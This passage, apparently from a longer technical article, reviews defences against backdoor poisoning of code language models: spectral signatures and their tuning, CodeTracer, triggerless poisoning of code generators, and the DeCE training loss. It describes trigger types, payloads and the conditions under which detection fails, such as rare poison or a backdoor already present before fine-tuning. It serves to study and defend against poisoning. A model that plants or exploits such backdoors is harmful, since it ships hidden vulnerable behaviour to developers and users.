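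Rare poison is harder to find. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction, the method is guaranteed to separate the two groups almost completely when their averages satisfy

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The guarantee requires the averages to be about $11\sigma$ apart at a poison rate of 5%, and about $155\sigma$ apart with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, as in the CodeTracer test. The method can still work without this guarantee, but *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that existing defences found no reliable pattern when there were very few poisoned samples. The attack in that paper targeted the component that finds example code for a model to imitate.

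### Tuning the method for code

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted spectral signatures to code in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020). Code varies in many harmless ways, so they scored examples along several directions, usually ten, instead of one.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether these usual settings are the best ones. Their models summarised Python functions, and the payload was a fixed sentence that described the code as safe. They tested three triggers, each at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data. The fixed trigger always added the same code or name, the generated trigger varied at random, and the adaptive trigger changed names to suit each function. Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded every time.

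The researchers tried 28 versions of the defence on each attack, varying the number of directions, the model that produced the representations, and the share of the data to remove. The table shows the attack success rate after the defence, in per cent, with the usual settings before the slash and the best settings after it.

| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 / 0 | 98.25 / 28.07 | 100 / 42.11 |
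| Generated | 0 / 0 | 100 / 4.29 | 100 / 99.02 |
| Adaptive | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 38.95 / 13.68 |

Le and colleagues say that the usual settings were worse in six of the nine cases, by an average of 41.67 percentage points, but the table shows a difference in only five cases, with an average of 50 points. The researchers chose the best settings after measuring attack success for each version, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

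The number of directions mattered most at a poison rate of 1%, where attack success averaged 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with three or fewer. This makes sense because rare poison has little effect on the main directions of variation. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better, but well within the margin of error. Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered average attack success from 78.44% to 67.29%. At a poison rate of 1%, however, at least 14 of every 15 examples removed are clean when 15% of the data is removed.

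The best number of directions therefore depends on the poison rate, which a defender normally doesn't know. Le and colleagues suggest estimating it from test scores. If the attacker has also poisoned the test data, an unexpectedly high score would indicate a high poison rate, because a model can score well on that data by repeating the payload.

They also found that the share of poison removed poorly predicts whether the attack still works. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, and the defender removes 1,500 examples, including 900 of the poisoned ones. The defender has removed 90% of the poison, but 100 of the remaining 8,500 examples, about 1.2%, are still poisoned. In this study, the attack was completely successful even when only 1% of the examples were poisoned. The share of the remaining data that is clean predicted the outcome better, but a company can't calculate it for a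 suspect corpus, because that requires knowing which examples are poisoned, as researchers do when they plant the poison themselves.

The method also did less well on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters. At a poison rate of 1%, the tuned version still left attack success at 100% for the fixed trigger, 50% for the generated one and 12.5% for the adaptive one. One reason for such failures may be that ordinary properties of the code, such as its length, hide the trigger, as in the second version of the worked example. In the main experiment, the missed examples tended to be longer than the detected ones with one model's representations and were shorter with the other's.

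Poisoned examples are even harder to detect when they contain no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested this by replacing secure answers with vulnerable ones that did the same job, leaving the requests unchanged. Spectral signatures, a clustering method and static analysis all failed to reliably separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

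### Preventing the model from learning the backdoor

An earlier approach left the poisoned examples in the data and changed how the model learned from them. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observed that code models learn the main patterns in their data first and the backdoor later. In one test, the attack's success rate jumped to nearly 90% by the third pass through the data.

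The standard training loss for a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token in the training example. This loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so an unexpected payload produces a very large loss. Deceptive cross-entropy, or DeCE, mixes the model's prediction with the training answer. Leaving out a small adjustment for overconfidence, the loss after $t$ passes is

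$$-\ln\bigl(\alpha^t p+1-\alpha^t\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is slightly below 1. With $\alpha=0.99$, the loss after 20 passes can't exceed about 1.7. It is almost the same whether $p$ is one in 10,000 or one in a million, so training does little to make a very unlikely payload more likely.

DeCE kept attack success at or below 0.05% in the main tests, which used five small models. In a later test on the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, it lowered attack success on HumanEval from 63.41% to 1.22%. The model solved 31.71% of the problems, close to the 32.93% solved by a model trained on clean data.

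An attacker who knew about DeCE could add enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the payload as one of the main patterns, though a defender might then notice them in the data. DeCE may also give less protection against a payload that resembles a common mistake, because the model would already assign it a fairly high probability. Most of the payloads in the tests were more conspicuous, such as an endless loop.

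### Who can use these methods

All three methods require access to the training data. CodeTracer and spectral signatures search that data, and DeCE also requires control of the training. A company that fine-tunes a model on code it has collected can use all three, but someone who has only downloaded the finished model has to rely on scanners that work without the data. An outsider could also search the training set if the model's maker published all of it, but an attacker who releases a backdoored checkpoint is unlikely to include the poisoned examples.

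Many companies fine-tune a downloaded model on their own files. They can search those files but not the original model's training data, and CodeTracer was tested on the assumption that the original model was clean. If the backdoor was there before fine-tuning, CodeTracer might find nothing, or it might flag harmless files that happen to contain the same flaw. The company would then delete those files and retrain, but the backdoor could remain.
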